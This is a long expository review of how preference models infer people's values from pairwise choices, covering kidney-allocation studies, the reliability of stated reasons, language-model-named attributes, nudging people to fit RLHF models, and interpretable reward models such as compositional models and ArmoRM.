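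Logistic regression makes the stronger assumption that every curve is a straight line. The difference between two patients' scores is then a weighted sum of the differences in their attributes, and putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the logistic regression model.

Cousins and colleagues derive the curve from another classical assumption, that adding options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two existing ones. The ratio for A and C is then the ratio for A and B times the ratio for B and C, as in the example with odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying ratios adds their logarithms, so the score difference must be the logarithm of the odds, which gives the Bradley–Terry curve. Noothigattu and colleagues used a closely related model with a curve based on the normal distribution.

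We can measure how much each assumption simplifies the model by counting the parameters an analyst would have to estimate for patients with four attributes of three levels each.

| Assumptions | Resulting model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span | A separate score for every patient | 80 |
| The same, with one context attribute | A set of curves for each level of the context | 20 |
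| The same, with no context | One curve for each attribute | 8 |
| The same, with straight lines | One weight for each attribute | 4 |

The axioms of Cousins and colleagues exclude tallying, one of the heuristics that motivated their model. Cousins and colleagues describe the axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory because weak transitivity alone doesn't presuppose a utility function, but their theorem shows that it produces one when combined with complementarity and codomain span. People who use tallying may not have a utility function. For example, suppose three patients score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three attributes, with higher scores better. By tallying, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each time by two attributes to one. When fitting the model, Cousins and colleagues average the edited scores and call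 this tallying, but an average, unlike a count, depends on how large each advantage is.

Codomain span can't hold exactly in the kidney experiments either, because four attributes with three levels each give only 81 possible patients, too few to produce every probability between 0 and 1. The axioms are better understood as an idealisation. Cousins and colleagues describe them as the process a person would prefer to follow and note that real choices often depart from it.

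### Accuracy on real choices

The kidney choices come from two studies that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) describe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants compared 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in dependents, years of life gained, alcohol consumption and past crimes. In Study Two, they differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, time spent waiting, expected working hours and obesity.

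Cousins and colleagues removed repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks. This left 15 participants with an average of 383 answers each in Study One, and 40 with an average of 330 in Study Two. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Each two-stage model had one context attribute, and each of its curves could rise or fall, but not both. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is for simulated decision-makers.

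| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Generalised additive model (one flexible curve per attribute) | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |
| Neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |

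On real participants, the two-stage model gains at most one percentage point in accuracy over logistic regression, far less than the spread of five or six points. Part of that spread comes from some people being harder to predict than others under any model, so comparing the models person by person is fairer. In Cousins and colleagues' results for individuals, the two models are also about equally accurate for every participant.

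More flexibility often made predictions worse, as it did when Herin and colleagues allowed triples in their simulations. The generalised additive model can represent any weighted sum, yet it predicted less well than logistic regression. The two-stage model is also more flexible than logistic regression but did not lose accuracy, probably because Cousins and colleagues restrict it. They limit each curve to one direction and add a penalty that keeps the curves for different context levels similar.

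Two models can predict choices equally well but describe different ways of deciding. Boerstler and colleagues wrote a strict prominent-feature policy to compare with their participants' answers. It favours the patient with more dependents, and breaks ties by less alcohol use, then fewer crimes, then more life gained. If we score each attribute 0, 1 or 2 from worst to best, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 makes the same choice every time. One extra dependent adds 27, and the other three attributes together can offset at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26. The policy never trades one attribute against another, though someone reading the weights might think it does.

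### What the model says about participant P4

The case for the two-stage model therefore rests on its description of how people decide. Cousins and colleagues' main example is participant P4 from Study One. According to the fitted model, P4 cared most about dependents and alcohol, and hardly at all about past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, but a second added little. Years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents.

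No additive model can represent that last pattern. When two patients have the same number of dependents, the terms for dependents cancel out, as the mathematics marks did in the school example, so the number of dependents cannot change the weight given to years of life.

The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out answers, logistic regression 76%, and a decision tree 70%. Logistic regression identified the two attributes that mattered most to P4 and showed that crimes were unimportant. The tree captured the interaction between dependents and years of life, and showed that P4 saw little difference between one dependent and two.

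The tree's agreement is some support for the interaction, but a gain of two percentage points is only two or three answers in an average participant's test set of about 115. Cousins and colleagues' procedure also always selects a context attribute, because it compares the candidates with each other and not with a model that has no context. It selects the attribute using a fifth of the training answers, or about 54 for an average participant. The choice of a context attribute is therefore no evidence by itself that a person's preferences contain an interaction, and the curves for different context levels could still come out nearly identical.

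The apparent threshold is uncertain too. Patients in Study One had zero, one or two dependents. A person who considers only whether a patient has any dependents would strongly favor one dependent over none, but would be indifferent between one and two. A person who cares less about each additional dependent would also slightly favor two over one. These patterns are hard to tell apart with only three levels and noisy answers, but the two people could choose differently between a patient with one dependent and a patient with five.

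Cousins and colleagues had not yet tested whether users understand or trust these models, and they say such studies are needed. The results can't be assumed, because in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

### Simulated decision-makers

Nobody knows P4's true rule, so Cousins and colleagues also wrote rules for five simulated decision-makers, based on heuristics from interviews about kidney decisions. They generated 1,000 choices from each. One decision-maker, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient with the higher total after the noise.

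The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, showing a jump between zero and one dependents and another at about six years of waiting. Neither was easy to see in the logistic model or the tree. The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's choices, logistic regression 74% and the tree 68%. Because of the noise, even an exact copy of the rule would be right only about 84% of the time when the patients are one point apart, and half the time when they are tied.

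The two-stage model cannot reproduce all of DM1's rule, though. DM1 gives one point for more years of life, however large the gap. Any curve that adds one point from 5 years to 10 and another from 10 to 20 must add two from 5 to 20, where DM1 would still give one.

This limitation matters more for DM5, which uses pure tallying. DM5 was the only simulated decision-maker for which the two-stage model did not predict better than the alternatives. The other four follow rules with thresholds, diminishing returns or a fixed order of priority, which suit the two-stage model better. The simulations are good evidence that the model can recover such rules from 1,000 choices, and they confirm that it struggles with people who only count advantages.

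### People who change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues collected the kidney data to find out whether people give the same answer when asked again. They included the same six pairs of patients in every session, changing the order of the patients and attributes so that participants were less likely to recognise them. Three pairs had an obvious answer and three were meant to divide opinion. In Study Two, people chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time in the obvious pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time in the divisive ones. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

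Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. People's answers to a divisive pair were also less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Kim and colleagues had found a related pattern in the Moral Machine data, where people took longer over dilemmas for which the researchers' model gave less certain predictions.

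Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to each session separately. They measured how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients.

| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions by the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions answered by a fixed policy | 88.3% | 88.6% |

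A fixed policy doesn't reach 100% self-agreement because each session has only about 60 answers to learn from. People's self-agreement was lower than the policy's, and only about six percentage points higher than their agreement with others. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had more data.

Boerstler and colleagues take the lower self-agreement as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But they compared people with a policy that never made an error, and a person with constant values and some randomness in their choices would also agree with themselves less often than that policy. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a fixed utility difference of 1.8 between two patients picks the one they value more 86% of the time, about as often as people chose their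 usual patient in the divisive pairs. A fairer comparison would use a policy with that much randomness.

This instability limits how accurate any model can be. Averaged over the six repeated pairs, people in Study Two gave their usual answer 93% of the time. If the other pairs were about as difficult, a better model could improve on logistic regression's 89% accuracy by only about four points. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs, so their data can't confirm this.

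Unstable answers also make it harder to learn the form of a person's rule. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people answer least reliably when the two patients are nearly equal, and that these pairs are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. To tell a threshold from a gradual curve, an analyst would have to ask about these pairs repeatedly, on different days.

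### People who would rather not choose

In the kidney studies, participants had to choose every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave some people the option of flipping a coin to decide who gets the kidney. In a pilot with 15 pairs of patients, 62 people had this option and 60 did not. Those with the option used it for 275 of their 930 answers.

Many people who flipped a coin to decide between two patients must have had a leaning that a forced choice would have revealed. The more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes from people who had to choose. Among people who could flip a coin instead, the share was 89% with the flips dropped and 77% with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Analysts often assume that undecided people see the options as equal, but if that were so, both methods would have given the same result as forced choices.

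McElfresh and colleagues then used 40 answers from each person in a larger group to compare several explanations of why people flip a coin. A person might flip a coin when the patients' utilities are close, when they are far apart, when both patients seem undeserving, when both seem deserving, or when neither patient is better on every attribute. The researchers wrote a formula for each explanation, with a weighted sum for utility and a number for how readily the person flips the coin. They fitted each formula to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20.

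No single explanation worked best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the idea that people flip it when the patients are close predicted the new answers best for 29, and the idea that they flip it when both patients seem deserving did so for 22. For 11 people, the best predictor was the odd idea that they flip it when one patient is much better than the other, which suggests that with 20 answers the comparison picks up some noise. People can therefore have different reasons for avoiding a choice, and a model that treats this as a tie will be wrong about many of them.

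A neural network was the best predictor for 30 of the 106 people but did badly for many others. For the typical person, it gave the observed answer a probability of about 96% on the training data and 32% on new answers, which is slightly worse than guessing among the three possible responses. The formulas based on closeness and on both patients being deserving gave new answers a probability of about 43%. The neural network that Cousins and colleagues trained on hundreds of answers per person nearly matched logistic regression, but 20 answers are too few for such a flexible model.

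Language models also have trouble reproducing people's indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that further training on people's choices about who should get a kidney makes the models undecided more often, but not reliably in the same cases as people.

Forcing a choice can also distort the weights. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most of those who were allowed to flip a coin preferred to do so. If a person forced to choose picks the lighter drinker 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the one-drink difference a utility of about 2.9. A reader would take this for a strong conviction about alcohol, although the same person might prefer to flip a coin.

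## What people say about their reasons, and what happens when they correct the model

Researchers often can't tell from choices alone whether someone applies a threshold or cares less about each further unit, or whether an answer reflects a conviction or a reluctant guess. They can learn more by asking people for their reasons, or by showing people what a model has inferred and letting them correct it. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and they can prefer a corrected model that predicts their choices no better than the original.

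### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each interviewee imagined advising a hospital committee on its rules. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained each choice. In the first pair, the patients differed only on two attributes that the interviewee had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and were ones on which many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had changed their answers. The interviewees also disagreed with one another on these pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

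Ten interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a straight line cannot represent. Three people, for example, considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four people counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years. That threshold came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

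While explaining their views, four interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change them. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 urged caution and wanted people to oversee it. The sample is too small to estimate how common each way of deciding is among the public.

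After the three pairs, interviewees rated how well five descriptions matched the way they had decided. Many picked "give each attribute a weight and add them up" as the best match, but they could say only which attributes weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused the rule they had used with the rule they would recommend to a hospital. Keswani and colleagues found the reasons people gave while choosing more informative than these ratings.

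### Which of these rules a formula can represent

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. How far the problem goes depends on the rule.

| Rule an interviewee described | Weighted sum | Additive model with curves | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only whether a patient has dependents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Count child dependents only if the patient is young | No | No | Yes |
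| Go by years of life gained, and look at dependents only if those are close | No | No | No |

An additive model can represent the rule about dependents exactly, although Keswani and colleagues treat thresholds as a failure of additivity. The model's curve for dependents jumps between zero and one dependents and is flat after that. The rule about young patients does need an interaction.

No utility function can represent the last rule, even with interactions added, because the rule's choices can form a cycle, as they can with tallying. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. A beats B because their years are close and A has more dependents, and B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because their years are not close and C would gain more.

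A model with fixed weights can also produce some of the behavior that people describe as if it involved interactions. One interviewee reported putting more weight on waiting time in the last pair because the patients differed less in other ways. Suppose a year of waiting is always worth 1 point and a dependent is always worth 3. A four-year advantage in waiting then loses to a two-dependent advantage (4 points against 6) but beats a one-dependent advantage (4 against 3), so waiting decides only the second case although its weight is the same in both.

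If the interviewees described their rules correctly, the interviews are strong evidence against straight lines and weaker evidence against additive models. This matters less for prediction, since a weighted sum predicted about 90% of people's choices in Cousins and colleagues' kidney data.

### Whether people know their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic grounds for doubting people's stated reasons. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

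Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons pick a cause that seems plausible rather than observing their own thinking. In another study, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

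On this account, people correctly report what influenced their choices when the influences are noticeable and plausible as causes. The position of a pair of stockings meets neither condition, but a kidney patient's dependents and expected years of life meet both, because the person deciding sees them in a short list. People may therefore be right about the weight they give to dependents but fail to notice that the order of the list affected them.

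Newer evidence supports this more hopeful view for choices between options with listed attributes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these averages slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own process more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring their reasons from those choices.

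People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about how much weight they had given each one. On a standardised scale where 1 is a perfect linear match, the relationship between what people reported and what was fitted to their choices was 0.52 to 0.74 for weights, but only 0.22 to 0.27 for shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Part of this gap may arise because shortcuts are harder than weights to infer from choices, which makes the comparison for shortcuts less reliable.

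This is a problem for the kidney interviews, because their evidence against linear models consists of people's reports about how they combine and transform attributes. Three choices per person are also too few to check such reports. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants used the standard weighted-sum method. But around half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, and a weighted sum with one non-zero weight would produce the same choices.

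A person's stated rule is more useful as a hypothesis to test than as an established fact. For example, if someone says they consider only whether a patient has dependents, an analyst has reason to include patients with many dependents and check whether the number also affects the person's choices.

### Turning reasons into readable attributes

Interviewing everyone is expensive. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model suggest reasons people might have for their choices, then use each person's choices and corrections to work out which reasons apply to them. The method starts with text descriptions of options, such as films or responses to moral dilemmas, and an embedding of each option. It has five steps.

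1. The researchers draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, or 1,000 reasons in all.
3. It groups these into themes and turns the themes into named attributes with a description of each end. For privacy, one end is public exposure and the other is keeping personal matters private. For the experiments, the researchers kept the ten attributes on which the options varied most.
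4. For each attribute, the language model compares options two at a time, judging for example which of two actions is more private. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds a direction in the embedding space for each attribute. The direction is a set of weights, one for each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers, whose weighted sum comes as close as possible to the option's score.

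The ten attributes for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and privacy, and those for films include emotional depth, action and humour. Each option now has ten named numbers instead of 4,096 unnamed ones. The rest of the model is additive and uses the Bradley–Terry formula, like the one for jobs.

People can correct the model after each choice. The screen shows three statements about the attributes on which the two options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Each statement's wording depends on how far the chosen option exceeds the other on that attribute. In one version of the experiment, participants affirm or remove each statement. In another, they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

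Suppose humour comes up after four choices, and the statements have values of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. A person who removes the negative statement and affirms the others gets an average of (0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/4 = 0.175, because a removed statement counts as zero. If they could instead change it to "like", worth 0.1, the average would be 0.2. The program rescales the averages for all ten attributes so that together they are as large as the weights fitted to choices alone. It then looks for the weights that minimise

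misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared gaps between the weights and the edits)

A larger λ keeps all the weights small, and a larger μ pulls them closer to what the person said. If μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

### What the edits did to accuracy and approval

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable response to everyday dilemmas, and in the other, 449 chose which film they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of each sample only made choices, a third could also affirm or remove statements, and a third could also change their level. To measure accuracy, they fitted the model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 20.

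For people who only made choices, the comparison was between the ten named attributes and ten random directions in the embedding space. For the others, it was between the model with their edits and the same model without them. These participants also saw each model's summary of their preferences and rated which summary they preferred on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the edited model. The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points, both with the values of λ and μ that worked best for other participants and with the values used during the experiment.

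| Comparison | Gain, tuned settings | Gain, live settings | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemmas** | | | |
| Named attributes over random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Changing their level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| **Films** | | | |
| Named attributes over random directions | +6.8 | +4.6 | |
| Affirming or removing statements | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
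| Changing their level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

Random directions are a weak baseline because they have no particular connection with how films or dilemmas differ, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named attributes with the first ten principal components, the ten directions that together capture the most variation between options. The named attributes captured about 15% of that variation in both experiments, while the principal components captured roughly 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films. Even so, the named attributes predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, the reasons written by the language model made the choice model readable while leaving it about as accurate as a standard method that uses no reasons.

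All of these models reduce the embedding to ten numbers, so the comparisons don't show how well a penalised model using all 4,096 would do. Twenty choices are also very few for estimating ten weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people who cared about only two or three of the attributes and chose according to the model's own formula. Even for these simulated people, the unedited model predicted only about 59% of choices on dilemmas and 65% on films. Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and the edited and unedited models converged as choices accumulated.

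On films, affirming and removing statements did not improve accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries and rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. Their preference was stronger than on dilemmas, where the same edits brought the largest gain in accuracy. The gap between accuracy and approval on films was wider still at the live settings, which produced the summaries that participants read. At those settings, neither kind of edit reliably improved accuracy, but participants preferred the edited summaries in both cases, so a company that measured only satisfaction would conclude that the edits had worked.

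One likely reason is that the edited summary contains the participant's own corrections. People would tend to recognise themselves in it even if the corrections described how they like to see themselves and not how they choose. Someone can sincerely say they love emotional depth and still pick the action film, so approval of the summary can't replace a test on new choices. The correction can still be useful, because the person may want recommendations that suit the taste they described.

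Some of the gain in accuracy may also arise because the edits influence people's later choices. A person who has just affirmed that they prioritise moral integrity may try to live up to it in the next dilemma. Comparing two models on the same choices cannot separate this effect from a more accurate description of preferences the person already had.

The form of the model also limits what a correction can express. Suppose someone puts moral integrity first except when honesty would expose a friend's private life. They might choose "prioritize" after five dilemmas and "downplay" after five others. These levels have equal and opposite values, so the edits average to zero and pull the weight on integrity towards zero, as if the person didn't care about it. The person's edits contain enough information to find an interaction between integrity and privacy, but a model with one weight per attribute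 can't represent it.

### Attributes without a settled meaning

Editing a weight on "creativity" or "emotional depth" works only if the program scores those attributes roughly as the person understands them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes may inherit biases from the language model that writes and scores them, and they did not check the attributes against an outside list.

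In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) study this problem using descriptions of what makes a good school essay. They call a description soft if it allows many valid interpretations. For example, "well argued" is soft, while having an introduction, a body and a conclusion is fairly definite. In a preliminary study with 62 people, some wrote down how they would interpret each description and others rated how soft it was. Descriptions that people interpreted in more ways also got higher softness ratings, with a correlation of 0.73.

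Attrify estimates the softness of a description by having a language model write ten ways to check whether an essay fits it, then measuring how much they differ. If the score is high, Attrify prompts the user to clarify. Otherwise it proposes a short program that calculates the attribute for every essay, with an explanation of what it measures. The user can accept, reject or refine the program.

In the main study, 32 people used both Attrify and an ordinary chat assistant that proposed programs after every answer. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any question. Twelve preferred Attrify, 16 preferred the assistant and four had no preference. However, they ended up with fewer near-duplicate attributes when they used Attrify.

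Further clarification made descriptions softer about as often as it made them more definite. Of 184 steps from one answer to the next on the same topic, 85 raised the softness score and 89 lowered it. One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then for empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and a discussion that tied the findings together, and the score rose from 39 to 62. Each requirement gave more detail about what the participant wanted, but also added something new to define. Attrify kept asking another participant how to tell that an essay was good, and the participant complained of the program's "fundamental absence of taste".

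Participants accepted about nine in ten of the proposed attributes with either tool. Holter and colleagues then ran the programs on 200 essays. They found that 63% of the programs relied on fixed word lists and 38% returned zero for more than half the essays. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality, but a program that gives most essays the same score does little to distinguish them. When asked whether they had been able to correct mismatches between what they meant and what the tool proposed, 16 participants answered "not applicable", which suggests they had noticed none.

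Holter and colleagues haven't yet had independent judges compare the programs with what participants said they wanted, so nobody knows how many of the accepted programs were wrong. But acceptance is weak evidence that a program was right, even though each came with an explanation of what it calculated. If a preference model put a large weight on "originality", a reader would think the person values originality, when the program might only count how often certain words appear.

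### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Interviews and edits adapt the model to the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to get people to answer as a given model assumes. Participants learn a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compare short stretches of driving.

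The researchers consider two main models of how people make these comparisons. In one, people prefer the stretch that earns more points. In the other, they prefer the stretch with less regret, the one whose moves lose fewer of the points the vehicle could have earned from where it started.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, so it can earn at most 50 − 5 = 45 points. In stretch A it makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin, earning −3 + 1 = −2 and ending eight moves away. From there it can still earn 42, for a total of 40, so the regret is 5. In stretch B it makes three moves towards the destination, earning −3 and ending two moves away. From there it can still earn 48, for a total of 45, so the regret is 0. A is better by 1 under the points model, and B is better by 5 under the regret model. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of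 choosing A is 73% under the points model and less than 1% under the regret model.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret people's answers. For example, if someone who judges by regret chooses B, an algorithm that assumes the points model may infer that coins are worthless or even harmful.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's answers closer to a model: showing them each stretch's points or regret, training them to calculate one or the other, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" For the points model, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for the regret model, which reflected better decision-making. The table shows where answers moved significantly closer to the intended model than a control group's did.

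| Method | People per group | Towards points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the calculated figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Displaying the figures only shows that people can be influenced, because it requires knowing in advance how many points everything is worth, which is what the algorithm is supposed to learn. The training in regret may not have carried over because it was tiring, as participants reported more trouble focusing. People's untrained answers were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

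Changing the question had small effects, some of them unintended. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. However, the only significant shift was towards the regret model.

When people's answers fit the assumed model more closely, the algorithm usually estimated the game's rewards better, but in one case it estimated them worse. People trained to add up points followed the points model closely, yet a vehicle using the rewards learned from their answers did worse than one using the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a lack of identifiability, meaning that such answers did not contain enough information to determine the right rewards.

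### When influence clarifies values and when it alters them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable assumption in their game, because every participant learned the same scoring system and tried to apply it. But the game didn't involve the participants' own values, so the experiments can't show how the methods would affect those values.

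A more specific question can make a person's values clearer when the original is ambiguous. "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the result or the driving, and a person with settled views might answer differently depending on how they take it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about both, since someone can truthfully say that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a bad decision. An algorithm learns more from the two answers together if each is labeled with its question.

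Training people to follow a formula can do the opposite. For example, one interviewee looked only at whether a kidney patient had any dependents. An analyst who wanted to use a weighted sum could teach this person to award one point for each dependent. Their choices would then fit the weighted sum better, but the model would record a value for the second dependent that the person never held. Neither the model's accuracy nor the consistency of the answers would reveal the mistake, because the training would have improved both.

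Analysts can look for such changes by asking about the same values in two sets of questions, one about outcomes and one about decisions. They could then interpret each set with the model that suits it and compare the results. If the two sets imply the same trade-offs, the wording probably affected only how the person expressed them. If they don't, either the questions changed what the person was aiming for or one of the models is wrong. With the trained kidney participant, the analyst could wait a few weeks and ask again about one dependent against two, without mentioning points.

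People sometimes change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow. The kidney interviewees may have been doing something similar when they described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided. A model of the recommended policy may be more useful to a hospital, but an analyst should know whether a model describes that policy or how people decided.

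The four interviewees who changed their minds are harder to classify. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after a transplant, but while comparing two patients began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life. The interview prompted this change, though the interviewee came up with the reason. Keswani and colleagues think such deliberation may be desirable if it gives a better picture of the preferences people end up with. The interviewers' briefing helped create the five-year threshold for waiting time, but even that differs from a rule taught in training. The interviewers told people a fact about dialysis and let them decide what followed from it, and many of them did not apply such a threshold.

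## Readable features in the feedback that trains language models

Companies that train chatbots rarely interview the people who compare answers or show them a summary to correct. Instead, they fit a reward model to large numbers of comparisons from many people. The model can predict choices well because it can use anything in the text, but training does not require its internal numbers to match properties that people have words for. It outputs a single score, so nobody can tell from the score whether an answer did well because it was accurate or because it was long.

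Developers need to know what raises the score, because a chatbot trained on it will produce more of whatever that is. Some researchers choose readable features in advance and learn only their weights. Others look for features in the comparisons and name them afterwards.

### Features chosen in advance

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues had a language model score every answer on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality, readability and excessive length. They added the answer's length as a 14th feature and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. The regression has the same form as the job formula, but with 14 weights instead of two.

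The weights are not always easy to interpret. When GPT-3.5 scored the answers, the largest weights on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. The weight on helpfulness explains little, because the people comparing the answers were judging helpfulness. When a smaller model, Flan-T5, did the scoring, the largest weight was 0.420, on a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". High scores on this feature apparently mean that an answer does consider the context, because in the published examples, which GPT-3.5 scored, a correct answer about the Mona Lisa gets 2.588 and a wrong one gets −0.239. A reader who saw only the feature's name and weight would conclude instead that people prefer answers that ignore the context.

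Having so few weights made the compositional model harder to exploit. Go and colleagues had a chatbot write many answers to each question and took the one a preference model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, the top answer is more likely to owe its score to a mistake in the model. To measure this, they treated another reward model's scores as the truth and trained an ordinary preference model and a compositional one on choices generated from those scores. As the number of answers grew, the ordinary model's scores drifted further from the truth than the compositional model's did.

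Claude 2, with no human judges, also compared each model's favourite of 16 answers with one picked at random. On HH-RLHF, with both models built on Flan-T5, Claude preferred the compositional model's favourite 74% of the time and the ordinary model's 59%. On a dataset of Reddit answers, the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to show which model was better.

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe using the same weights for every request as "too rigid", since safety matters a great deal for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 named ratings for each answer, including correctness, verbosity and safety. A second network, called a gate, uses the request to set a weight for each rating. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

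Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, A scores 0.83 overall and B scores 0.36. If the request is dangerous and the gate sets the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.78, so the ranking reverses even though the ratings are the same. Models built this way are called mixtures of experts, with each rating acting as one expert.

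Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the answer, so a weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the tendency to favour long answers on average, though they could still have an advantage for particular kinds of request.

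ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same network scored 83.6, and a model more than 40 times as large scored 89.3. Some of ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley–Terry model may come from the extra rating data it used. The gate is a neural network with three hidden layers, so a reader can see the weights it produces for a request but not why it produces them.

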